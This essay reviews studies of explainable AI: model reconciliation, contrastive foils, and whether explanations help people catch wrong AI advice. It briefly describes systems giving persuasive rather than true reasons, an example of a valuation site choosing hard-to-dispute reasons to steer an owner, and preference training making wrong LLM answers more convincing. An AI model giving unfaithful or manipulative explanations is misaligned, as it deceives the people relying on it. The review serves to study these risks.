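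Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, start from a fuller model of the user. Their method, model reconciliation, is for robots and other systems that plan a series of actions. The robot has a model of what each action requires, does and costs. The human has their own idea of that model, which may be wrong. A plan that is the cheapest in the robot's model can therefore look wasteful to the human. An explanation is a set of corrections to the human's model that makes the plan look best there too:

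cost of the plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that does this. To find it, a program starts from the human's model and tries adding one correction, then two, and so on, stopping as soon as a set works.

One example is Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves with its arm out and its body raised. To carry a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the danger would leave out the tuck. Their model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. The minimally complete explanation contains only the first fact, because it is enough to rule out any shorter plan.

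Such a short explanation can stop working if the person later learns that Fetch also has to lower its body, but not that tucking the arm does this. They will then expect an extra crouch, and the plan will look wrong again. Sreedharan and colleagues define a longer explanation that still works whatever the person learns next. For Fetch, this explanation is that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it.

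The same idea applies to the owner, who expected 500,000 because the two houses seemed alike. The first table shows that they differ in floor area, boiler and garden. Correcting the floor area brings the owner's expected price down to 445,000, and then correcting the boiler brings it to 425,000. If the aim is to get within 10,000 of the tool's price, those two facts are enough and the explanation can omit the garden. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case, amounts to model reconciliation with someone whose own model is empty. In that sense, a list of factors is an explanation for an owner who had no idea what the house was worth.

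People seem to explain things in a similar way. In one study that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, participants explained a robot's route to a teammate with a different map. When asked to give as little information as possible, they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. In another study, most participants could tell from the explanations whether a robot's route was valid and the shortest available.

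The method assumes that the system is right, which is a serious limitation for anyone checking for errors. If somebody typed 95 square metres into the tool instead of 115, the explanation would "correct" the owner's figure to 95, though the owner would at least see the disputed fact. The method also assumes that the system has an accurate model of the human's beliefs, and that the human reasons perfectly from them. Sreedharan and colleagues partly relax the assumption about beliefs by letting the system consider several possible models of the human, but the number of models grows quickly. If the owner may or may not know each of 10 facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. The system can look for an explanation that works for all of them, or ask the owner questions to narrow them down.

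*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less knowledge of the user. In its example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. The owner knows the cake has to stay cool, so the question is probably why it isn't in the expected place. The robot may have moved the cake because it is too big for the fridge or because the evening is cold enough. The owner may be missing either fact.

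The robot keeps a record of which of its facts and rules the user seems to share. A fact the user told it gets the most support, one the user has seen gets less, and one the user has merely gone along with gets less still. When the user asks why, the robot gives the fact or rule it used that has the least support. For example, if it has put food elsewhere before because the fridge was too small, and the user didn't object, it will mention the temperature outside instead.

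A valuation tool could do something like this without knowing that the owner expected 500,000. Suppose the owner entered the boiler's age, while the floor area came from a public register the owner has never seen. The floor area would have the least support, so the tool would show it first. The owner is also most likely to have missed an error there.

Spillner and colleagues haven't tested the proposal on users. They acknowledge that if several facts have no support, the method can't choose between them. Someone who estimates a house's value once in ten years would have almost no record for the method to use. They also note that medicine and law may need explanations that are complete or the same for everyone, which this method would not produce.

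### When the system doesn't know the foil

A contrastive explanation needs a foil, the outcome the person expected instead, and systems seldom have it. The owner expected 500,000 because of a sale they had heard about but never entered into the tool. Another person could learn this in a minute of conversation, but a click on "Why this price?" doesn't give the system that information.

Many techniques for generating contrastive explanations select the foil automatically, usually the alternative that would take the smallest change to the input. Buçinca and colleagues object that this alternative depends on the model and may not be what any person expected. If a price estimate is 420,000, the nearest alternative is 421,000, but someone surprised by the estimate is unlikely to be asking why it wasn't 421,000.

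The simplest remedy is to let the user name the foil, the outcome they expected instead. The valuation site could follow a click with "What price did you expect?", and a chatbot user can type "why not 500,000?" without prompting. Sreedharan and colleagues show that a named foil can shorten the explanation, because the system only has to show that its plan is at least as good as the one the user has in mind, rather than as good as every plan the user might imagine. The user can then raise another alternative. If the user gives only a figure of 500,000, without a reason, the tool could still show similar houses that it values at about 500,000 and list how they differ from the owner's.

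Sometimes the user has already named the foil. When a robot refuses a request, for example, the foil is the action the person asked for. *Explainable AI*, a later set of slides by Riveiro, reports a study of robots that refused requests. Participants generally found the robots' explanations clear and helpful, but some wanted to ask follow-up questions.

A system can also ask for the user's answer before giving its own. Buçinca and colleagues had one group make a first choice and then read how the AI's choice differed from it. This group learned as much and decided as accurately as people who read a contrast with a predicted choice, but felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI. People seem to dislike having to commit to an answer first, since earlier studies also found that they don't enjoy getting an AI's help after they have decided.

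Predicting the foil avoids that problem. Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model to predict what an average person would choose. People learned somewhat more from a contrast with this prediction than from a contrast with a random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that a good guess is much better than a bad one. They suggest that a model of each individual might do better. Riveiro's 2024 slides mention a plan to predict the foil from people's eye movements, and Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a project that will model the expectations of clinicians and teachers who use AI.

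A system that knows what someone expected could also use that knowledge to persuade them. Miller notes that when an explanation is meant to create trust, a less likely but more convincing reason may work better than the true cause. A valuation site that earns a fee from quick sales, and knows that the owner hopes for 500,000 because of the neighbour's sale, could cite whichever difference between the houses is hardest for the owner to dispute.

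## Does reading the explanation help people catch the error?

An owner who clicks "Why this price?" to check for a mistake is counting on the reasons to look wrong when the price is wrong. The earlier calculations assumed this happens for half of wrong prices. Experiments test whether reasons help people catch errors by giving them right and wrong advice, with and without reasons, and recording how closely they follow the wrong advice. Reasons have usually helped little, and have sometimes made people follow wrong advice more closely.

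### Job applicants with scores that were too low

In one such test, the explanations should have exposed the error. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 German speakers to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score between 0 and 100 per cent, supposedly from an algorithm, then gave their own score. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low, measured against the earlier judgements of six graduate students in organisational psychology.

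Half the participants also saw a bar chart with each score. It rated the applicant from −2 to +2 on five criteria from the job advertisement: work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office and English. When the score was too low, the researchers also lowered each bar by one or two points. For one applicant with an above-average grade and fluent English, the chart showed the grade as a strong negative and the English as a negative. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV should have seen that something was wrong.

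People did notice the wrong scores. On a five-point scale of how unexpected the algorithm's score was, they rated wrong scores 3.36 on average and accurate ones 2.74. They also trusted the algorithm less after a wrong score (2.53 compared with 2.97, out of five), and their own ratings differed from wrong scores by 27 points, compared with 15 for accurate ones.

Hunsicker and colleagues estimated how much of the effect of wrong scores expectation violation explained. Wrong scores raised expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each extra point was associated with a 0.72-point drop in trust. The product of the two, 0.45, accounts for the entire difference in trust. Each extra point was also associated with ratings 8.5 points further from the score. Multiplied by 0.62, this accounts for about 5.3 of the 12.3-point difference in distance. Some of the rest may arise because people who ignore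 the algorithm and rate from the CV alone will end up further from a wrong score than from a right one.

One weakness of the estimate is that the researchers varied the accuracy of the scores but only measured people's surprise, so people who distrusted the algorithm for other reasons may also have called its scores unexpected. The researchers had also registered a different model beforehand, and gave expectation violation this central role while writing the paper.

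The bar charts did not make the wrong scores seem more unexpected. People who saw the charts felt that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 out of five), but when the score was wrong, they stayed closer to it than people without a chart did. The researchers had designed the charts to have the opposite effect. When the score was accurate, the charts made little difference. The effect on wrong scores was small, with charts accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in how far people moved away from those scores, and it came from an exploratory analysis.

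Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that a feeling of understanding was enough to stop people looking further. This fits their data better than their other suggestion, that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy, because the charts did not raise people's ratings of trust or competence. They also point out that a number on the screen can pull people's own estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. A chart full of low bars may have added to that pull. An owner who would have corrected 420,000 to 480,000 might stop at 460,000 after reading five reasons why the house is worth so little.

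### Hiring decisions with heatmaps and charts

The same thing could happen with yes-or-no advice. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Each participant played a recruiter hiring a head of quality management at a car company and judged 16 CVs, half of which met a list of criteria. Some worked alone, while others saw the verdicts of an earlier screening, which were right three-quarters of the time.

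Across the experiments, people without advice judged between 68 and 73 per cent of the CVs correctly. People with advice judged 71 to 78 per cent correctly when it was right and 56 to 63 per cent when it was wrong. In the last experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points and right advice raised it by about 5, so the advice helped slightly overall only because most of it was right.

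In two of the experiments, it made little difference whether the advice came from a colleague or an AI. Two others added heatmaps, which coloured the words in the CV that had most influenced the AI's advice. The heatmaps did not help people reject wrong advice, even when they had unlimited time. That isn't surprising, because a dark patch over a job title shows that the AI gave it weight, but not whether the applicant meets the criterion. The reader still has to do the original task of checking the CV against the list.

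The last experiment used a chart that should have been easier to check. It had a bar for each criterion, green if the AI judged that the applicant fully met it and red if not. People were no better at rejecting wrong advice with the chart than without it, but their confidence changed. The table shows the statistical model's estimates of people's confidence in their decisions, on a scale of 1 to 7. People with no advice averaged 5.18.

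| Advice | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.40 | 5.36 |
| Incorrect | 4.97 | 5.31 |

Without the chart, people were less confident when the advice was wrong, even though they often followed it. With the chart, that drop in confidence almost disappeared. This matters because an owner who doubts the 420,000 figure may phone an estate agent, but a plausible list of reasons could remove the doubt without correcting the mistake.

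### More right answers without catching more errors

Some studies find that explanations improve people's decisions. This can be consistent with these results, because people can make more good decisions overall while catching fewer errors. Suppose a tool is right about 75 houses in 100. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and rejects 10 of the 25 wrong ones, making 70 good decisions. Explanations then make the user more likely to accept any answer, so they accept 68 of the right answers but reject only 7 of the wrong ones, making 75 good decisions.

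Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations improved people's decisions, but they also made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often was enough to produce more good decisions.

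The AI combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications, and some participants saw both. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, even though the researchers had set up the cases so that the AI was right just as often when they disagreed. Disagreement, which might have prompted a closer look, didn't change people's decisions. A valuation site that showed "photos: 425,000; records: 415,000" under its price could mislead an owner in the same way if both figures relied on the same wrong floor area.

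### How closely do people read?

An explanation can't help people catch an error if they hardly look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner and colleagues asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 cases, participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and then answered again. The AI was right in 11 cases. Some participants saw no reasons for its suggestions, while others saw the same reasons as highlights on the student's data, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

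To catch people who weren't paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it. In 45 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

Spillner and colleagues first suspected that participants weren't taking the task seriously, but people who answered within two seconds were right at least as often as those who took longer. The hidden instruction was also in an easy case, where the AI agreed with the first answer of everyone who saw it. People generally took about half as long over their second answer when the AI agreed with them. So they looked harder when the AI's suggestion surprised them, much as surprised people ask for explanations more often.

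Looking harder helped people only a little. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent of the time if it was wrong. They could somewhat tell good suggestions from bad ones, but they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the AI challenged. Their overall accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on their own to 72.3 per cent after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is about what the AI would have scored alone.

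Text was the most persuasive kind of explanation. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent. These subgroups were small and the researchers only described the differences, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But the effect is plausible. The AI gives a participant who chose "graduate" several reasons for "drop out" and none for "graduate", and the participant may not remember why they chose it.

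### Mazes, where explanations did help

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route marked on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

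The marked route made no clear difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers (overreliance) in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the result by the effort and benefit of each option. A person can accept the AI's route, which takes no effort but risks a mistake, solve the maze themselves, or check the route. A small maze is so easy to solve that the marked route saves almost no work. A large maze is hard to solve, but it is still fairly easy to follow the coloured line and see if it crosses a wall. Checking then becomes the best option, and people who check find the error.

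Further experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward for a correct answer. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation, because they had to trace every step themselves. When the marked route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of 1 cent, so they checked more when more money was at stake.

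A route marked through a maze makes an error very likely to show and takes little effort to read, which changes two terms in the rule for when asking is worthwhile. The reader can verify the answer with much less work than finding it would take. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations don't allow this. If an AI labels a review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, the highlights don't verify the label. Fok and Weld say the same of the explanations in most tasks that researchers have studied, such as predicting who will reoffend and spotting fake reviews.

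A house price falls somewhere between the two. The owner can check the facts that went into the estimate, but nothing on a panel can prove that the house is worth 420,000. If the panel gives the floor area as 95 square metres, the owner can measure it. There is nothing to measure the 45,000 deduction for the main road against. So a panel can help owners catch wrong inputs, but it does little to help them when the tool weighs correct facts badly.

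People don't always catch an error even when they can check the reasons. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants had the CV and could have compared it with the bars. But a low bar for fluent English is only odd, not impossible like a route through a wall, and the reader has to decide how odd it is. Judging a CV directly is probably not much harder than checking five bars, so the chart saved little work, just as the marked route did in a small maze. Participants in the maze experiments had also practised with the AI and learned which of their answers were right, so they could find out what a bad route looked like.

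People can also check an AI's answer by reading the original evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could click to read two documents that the AI had used. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for how certain the AI was, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

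People used wrong verdicts 39 per cent of the time when given reasons for the verdict, 32 per cent when given reasons for the certainty and 36 per cent when given neither. The differences weren't statistically significant. Having the documents to hand may have protected people from being misled by the reasons, but the experiment had no group without documents to test this. People also checked less when given reasons, opening all the documents 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent without reasons.

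Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also found that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. But Warren and colleagues note that people in an earlier experiment clicked on the sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, so the benefit may have come partly from the sources being there and looking credible.

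| Task and explanation | How the reader could spot an error | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, marked route | See the line cross a wall | People followed it less |
| Large maze, route in words | Trace every step | No clear change |
| CV, chart of five features | Judge whether each bar is fair | People stayed closer to it |
| CV, heatmap | Assess the applicant again | No clear change |
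| Claim, reasons and documents | Read the documents | No clear change |

### Reasons the model didn't use

Checking the reasons is useful only if they affected the output. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that users may accept an explanation without noticing that it is unfaithful. For example, a homeowner may believe a panel that lists the old boiler as the reason for a low price when the real cause is an incorrect floor area.

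In the earlier example, the tool was wrong in 8 of its 26 disagreements with the owner, or 31 per cent. If reading a faithful panel exposes half of all errors, an owner who finds nothing wrong with it should lower their estimate of the chance of error to 18 per cent. If the panel is unfaithful and exposes only one error in ten, the chance is still 29 per cent. The owner can't tell the two panels apart, so they will probably assume 18 per cent in both cases and feel safer than they should with the unfaithful one.

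Language models make this problem harder because they can write a convincing reason for almost anything. Even in the fairly favourable tests by Mayne and colleagues, some of the models' explanations misled every observer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

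| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their table, the full reasoning text produced just as large a gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, because people accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference, such as 54.2 versus 46.9 per cent, could easily be chance. The result for one-sided arguments matches the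 hiring and used-car experiments, where reasons for the advice didn't help people reject it when it was wrong.

The clearest evidence about faithfulness came from asking people whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the full reasoning texts. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards to defend the answer, so the arguments couldn't describe how the first model reached it. The reasoning texts came from the model that gave the answer, though Chen, Benton and colleagues showed in 2025 that even this kind of text doesn't always reflect what a model did.

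People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, and their judgement was correct 56 per cent of the time. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36 per cent, and their judgement was correct 67 per cent of the time. An owner who can't follow a chatbot's reasons for 420,000 could perhaps treat that as a warning instead of blaming themselves.

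Better models may make errors harder to see. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a reader can judge an answer from the justification that comes with it. Nineteen undergraduates judged competition maths answers correctly 83.6 per cent of the time without a justification and 80.9 per cent with one. That difference is too small to mean much, but these students were good enough at maths to judge the answers without help. When language models judged the same answers without time to reason, justifications raised their accuracy from 55 to 85 per cent. Justifications therefore seem to help most when the reader couldn't have judged the answer alone.

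Zhu and colleagues then ran a larger test with language models as judges, having found that the models' verdicts agreed moderately with the students'. They tested an open model called Tulu at different stages of its training, using wrong answers to school maths problems that a judge had misjudged without seeing the justification. After Tulu had learned from example answers, judges who read its justifications caught 72 per cent of these errors. After it was trained further to give responses that raters prefer, judges caught only 60 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this further training made wrong answers more fluent and removed signs of trouble that a reader could have used.

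They saw a similar pattern across seven models. The most accurate ones tended to give the justifications that helped least in judging an answer, mostly because they helped less with wrong answers. Surprise also becomes a weaker sign of error as a tool improves, so an owner using a very good chatbot would see fewer wrong prices but be less likely to recognise one. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but adding information from outside them did, for example by comparing several separate attempts at the same maths problem and pointing out where they conflicted.

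### People who choose to ask

Nearly all of these experiments showed reasons to everyone in a group, whether or not they wanted any. They measure the effect of displaying reasons, and Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction shows how different displaying reasons is from people reading them. An owner who clicks "Why this price?" has at least decided to look at the reasons.

An average over all users can hide opposite effects. Suppose an experiment shows everyone the AI's reasons, but only 20 users in 100 would have clicked a link to see them. Reading the reasons raises those users' chance of catching an error from 50 to 70 per cent. The other 80 glance at the reasons, feel reassured, and catch 45 per cent of errors instead of 50. The group still catches 50 per cent (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45), so the experiment would find no effect, even though the reasons helped the users who would have asked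 for them.

Explanations on request could also make people less likely to catch the error, because people mostly ask when they are in doubt, and people in doubt may be the easiest to persuade. Spillner and colleagues' participants were in a similar position whenever the AI disagreed with them, and they abandoned a third of their correct answers.

Comparing people who ask for an explanation with people who don't raises a different problem, because the two groups may already differ in how well they catch errors. For example, the people who ask might be more suspicious and catch 60 per cent of errors with no explanation, while the rest would catch 40 per cent. Even if the explanations were useless, the people who read them would then catch 20 percentage points more errors. The link Dhaliwal found between reading more feedback explanations and judging more accurately may partly reflect such a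 difference between people.

Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more often, while people who trusted it less relied more on the documents. Both correlations were small (0.26 and −0.29), and the researchers measured trust after the task, so using the explanations may have created some of the trust. If the same is true of house prices, the people who click "Why this price?" may include many who already half believe the price, while the most suspicious owners measure the floor area themselves.

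## Does detail on request work better than a fixed explanation?

Fewer people will read an explanation behind a "Why this price?" link than one in a panel under every price, but those who do are more likely to want it. At the earlier error rates, the tool is wrong about 10 of 100 owners' houses, and 26 owners disagree with it, including 8 of those 10. Assume that reading the reasons for a wrong price exposes the mistake half the time. If all 100 owners read the panel, they would find 5 errors. If the page has only a link, and half of the owners who disagree click on it, 13 owners would read the reasons and find 2 errors.

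But people skip much of what is on a page. If only one owner in five reads the panel properly, 20 readings expose one error. With these figures, the panel exposes more errors than the link only if over 40 per cent of owners read it. That many may not, given how briefly Spillner and colleagues' participants looked at many of the explanations they saw.

The calculation leaves out owners who accept a wrong price because a plausible list of reasons persuades them. We can't estimate how often this happens from the studies closest to this comparison, because they mostly measured trust, understanding or learning instead of errors caught.

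### Wanting detail until you have it

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, used the E-meter to test how much detail people want. The E-meter is a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. As the user types, a gauge fills and turns green for positive writing, or empties and turns red for negative. One version showed only this gauge, while the other also coloured each word according to its link with good or bad moods. Both versions used the same model, which adds up weights for 600 words. It learned these weights from 6,249 short entries by people who had also rated their own mood.

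Before using either version, 74 people watched both respond to Latin filler text, so that they couldn't react to particular words. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average compared with 4.24 for the gauge alone. Then they wrote about an emotional experience in each version. Afterwards, they split evenly, 37 to 37, on which version they would prefer to use in future, and they trusted the two equally.

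Thirteen people called the colours distracting, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others had seen the E-meter make a mistake. For example, one person's most negative thought was in the word "isolated", which the E-meter had marked as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge alone wrongly believed that it took the whole context of their writing into account, when both versions added up the same word weights.

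Springer and Whittaker then asked 12 students to think aloud while using the E-meter. Half saw the coloured words as they wrote, and the other half saw them only after finishing and clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The colours answered some of the students' questions but raised new ones. Several students were puzzled that the E-meter treated "I" as slightly negative, although other research links frequent use of the word to low mood. Four students thought the colours contradicted the gauge, for instance when a text had more green words than red but a negative rating. They hadn't realised that one strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones.

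In a later study, Springer (2019, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*) gave each of 41 people only one version. He measured expectation violation as the gap between a person's rating of their own writing and the E-meter's rating. The table shows his regression's predictions of how accurate people would judge the E-meter to be. Higher numbers mean more accurate.

| Gap between the two ratings | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
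|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The coloured words lowered people's opinion of the E-meter when it agreed with them and raised it when it didn't. The effect changed from negative to positive when the E-meter's rating differed from their own by about 1.3 points. Springer connects this to theories of conversation, in which people normally explain themselves only when something seems wrong. An explanation given for no obvious reason may therefore make the listener wonder what is wrong.

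This is probably the best argument for a link instead of a panel. If surprised people click more often, a link shows the detail to those whose opinion it improves without showing it to everyone else. But Springer's participants didn't choose whether to see the colours, so the study can't show that the people who would have asked are the ones who benefited.

A better opinion of the E-meter also wasn't necessarily more accurate. The model accounted for only a quarter of the variation in people's mood scores and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so someone who thought less of it after seeing how it weighed words had learned something true about it.

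### How long people look

Springer's next experiment measured how long people looked at the colours. Fifty-three people each wrote two pieces using the E-meter, and the colours appeared three times during each piece. Each time, participants first said how far the gauge was from their own view, then looked at the colours for as long as they liked and pressed a button to continue.

People looked longer when the gauge had surprised them. Each extra point of expectation violation, on a scale from 0 to 3, went with a 7.25 per cent increase in viewing time, or 23 per cent for the largest violation. Springer doesn't give the unit of time, but it was probably milliseconds. In that case, his model implies a typical view of about 3.8 seconds, and the largest surprise would have added less than one second.

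Familiarity seems to have mattered more. The first viewing was by far the longest, and was when most people said their understanding had improved. Later viewings were shorter, and people more often said these had made no difference. In a 2020 article, Springer and Whittaker conclude that users are more likely to consult an explanation while they are working out how a system operates. But in the experiment as Springer describes it, the colours appeared automatically, so the results show how long people read, not how often they would ask for an explanation.

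An owner who checks a house's value once in ten years is nearly always using the tool for the first time, so a short explanation of how it works may be worth reading even when the price looks right.

### Progressive disclosure and the errors it can hide

One of the 12 students clicked the button, saw the coloured words and tried to click it again. The student wanted bullet points explaining why the E-meter worked as it did, but there was nothing more to open. Springer and Whittaker took this as a hint for a design in which the E-meter would start with only the gauge and the button. The first press would show a sentence saying that the rating came from the positive and negative weights of the words. The second would highlight a few words that mattered most and that the model was most confident about. Further presses would show the remaining words, how the researchers had collected the data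 and a summary of the model.

Springer and Whittaker sketch a similar design for a program that predicts a patient's risk of disease. The program first shows the risk and a short explanation in plain language. On request, it shows the features that contributed most, then similar patients and what happened to them, and finally a tool for editing the patient's details to see how the risk changes. They didn't test either design.

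Progressive disclosure is much older than explainable AI. Nielsen (2026), in an article also called *Progressive Disclosure*, describes an experiment by John Carroll, who gave beginners a word processor with its advanced functions blocked. They took less time to learn to type a basic letter and scored better on a later comprehension test than people with the full program. The other group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the simpler version made impossible.

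That is good evidence for hiding controls, but it doesn't carry over easily to explanations. Hiding controls helped Carroll's beginners by preventing their own errors. When a tool gets a price wrong, the owner needs to see the error. Springer and Whittaker count hiding possible system errors as a benefit of a simple first layer, because it lets users form a rough idea of how the system works without losing confidence. That may suit a curious owner, but it doesn't help one who clicked to find out whether 420,000 was a mistake.

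Springer writes that designers need to correct users' false beliefs about a system, and that a doctor's software should perhaps encourage questions about its predictions instead of deference. But a first layer that hides errors works against both aims.

Later tests of the idea have mostly measured whether people like it. In *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar (2025) built prototypes that reveal explanations gradually for an AI text editor and a medical diagnosis tool. Feedback from 30 participants on the first and 50 on the second, including doctors and medical students, was favourable, and participants cared about the order in which explanations appeared. The studies didn't compare the prototypes with a fixed explanation, so they can't show whether gradual explanation works better.

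### A disappointing grade

The most direct test of how much to tell a surprised person comes from an online course, in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). The idea came from a university class where some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the marks statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor published the original and adjusted marks.

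In the experiment, 103 learners wrote an essay, graded it themselves and received a grade based on their classmates' marks, which software had adjusted for harsh or generous graders. One group saw only the grade. Another also read a short account of the adjustment, and a third saw that account plus each classmate's mark and how the software had changed it. The table shows the learners' average trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the learner's own.

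| What learners saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Explaining the procedure closed the gap between disappointed learners and the rest, but showing the individual marks reopened it. Among learners who got the grade they expected, the differences between the three versions were not statistically reliable. The groups were small, averaging 17 people for each figure in the table, and too few learners got a better grade than expected to study that group.

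Kizilcec suggests that the marks either confused people, who rated their understanding lower when they saw them, or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The marks may also have given some learners a good reason to object, such as one mark of 3 alongside four of 9. A measure of trust can't distinguish those learners from ones who were merely annoyed.

The explanation that restored trust was hard to check. Learners read that a statistical procedure had corrected for bias and saw the algorithm's name, but few of them could have assessed it. The line "our estimates draw on two million sales" is similarly hard to check. The individual marks were less reassuring, but a learner would need them to find an error. A designer who adjusts the level of detail to maximise trust could therefore end up removing that evidence.

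These results partly conflict with Springer's. Extra detail improved surprised people's opinion of the E-meter, but the most detailed explanation did not help disappointed learners. The kind of detail may explain the difference. Coloured words show how the gauge reached its position, while a list of marks mostly repeats the disappointing result in smaller parts. If so, what each layer of an explanation contains matters more than the number of layers.

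Kizilcec recommends explaining the procedure to people whose expectations a system has violated, and letting everyone else find out more if they wish. The experiment didn't test that arrangement. It compared three fixed explanations, and every learner in a group saw the same one.

### Making people ask

In Mao's 1995 experiment, people given links requested more deep explanations and made significantly more accurate decisions than people given the same content in plain text. "How" explanations, which trace the steps to a conclusion, made up 42 per cent of the deep explanations requested by people with links, compared with 28 per cent for people with plain text.

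So a second layer of explanation is of little use if it takes effort to open. The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice, because decisions can also become more accurate when people understand good advice better. It also doesn't compare requested explanations with automatic ones, because both versions of the program waited for users to ask.

Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) compared on-request and automatic explanations in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* They ran three-day training sessions for 67 junior insolvency accountants in Australia, who worked through cases with an expert system that advised whether to sell, close or keep running a failing company. In some sessions the trainees had to open the system's explanations themselves, and in others the explanations appeared automatically. The sessions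 also varied how the system laid out its 25 facts about a company, either alphabetically or in a map based on how experts relate them.

Before and after training, trainees arranged the 25 facts on a screen by how closely related they thought the facts were. Arnold and colleagues scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 for similarity to the combined arrangement of 14 experts, and treated scores above 0.3 as strong agreement. The table shows the scores after training.

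| Explanations | Alphabetical layout | Experts' map |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by the trainee | 0.197 | 0.272 |
| Shown automatically | 0.248 | 0.274 |

Automatic explanations seem to have helped trainees with the alphabetical layout and made almost no difference to those with the map. The evidence for an overall effect is thin. Arnold and colleagues call it significant, but the p-value is 0.10 and appears to be for a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.20. Firms also chose which session their staff attended, so the groups may have differed in ways the pre-training score doesn't capture.

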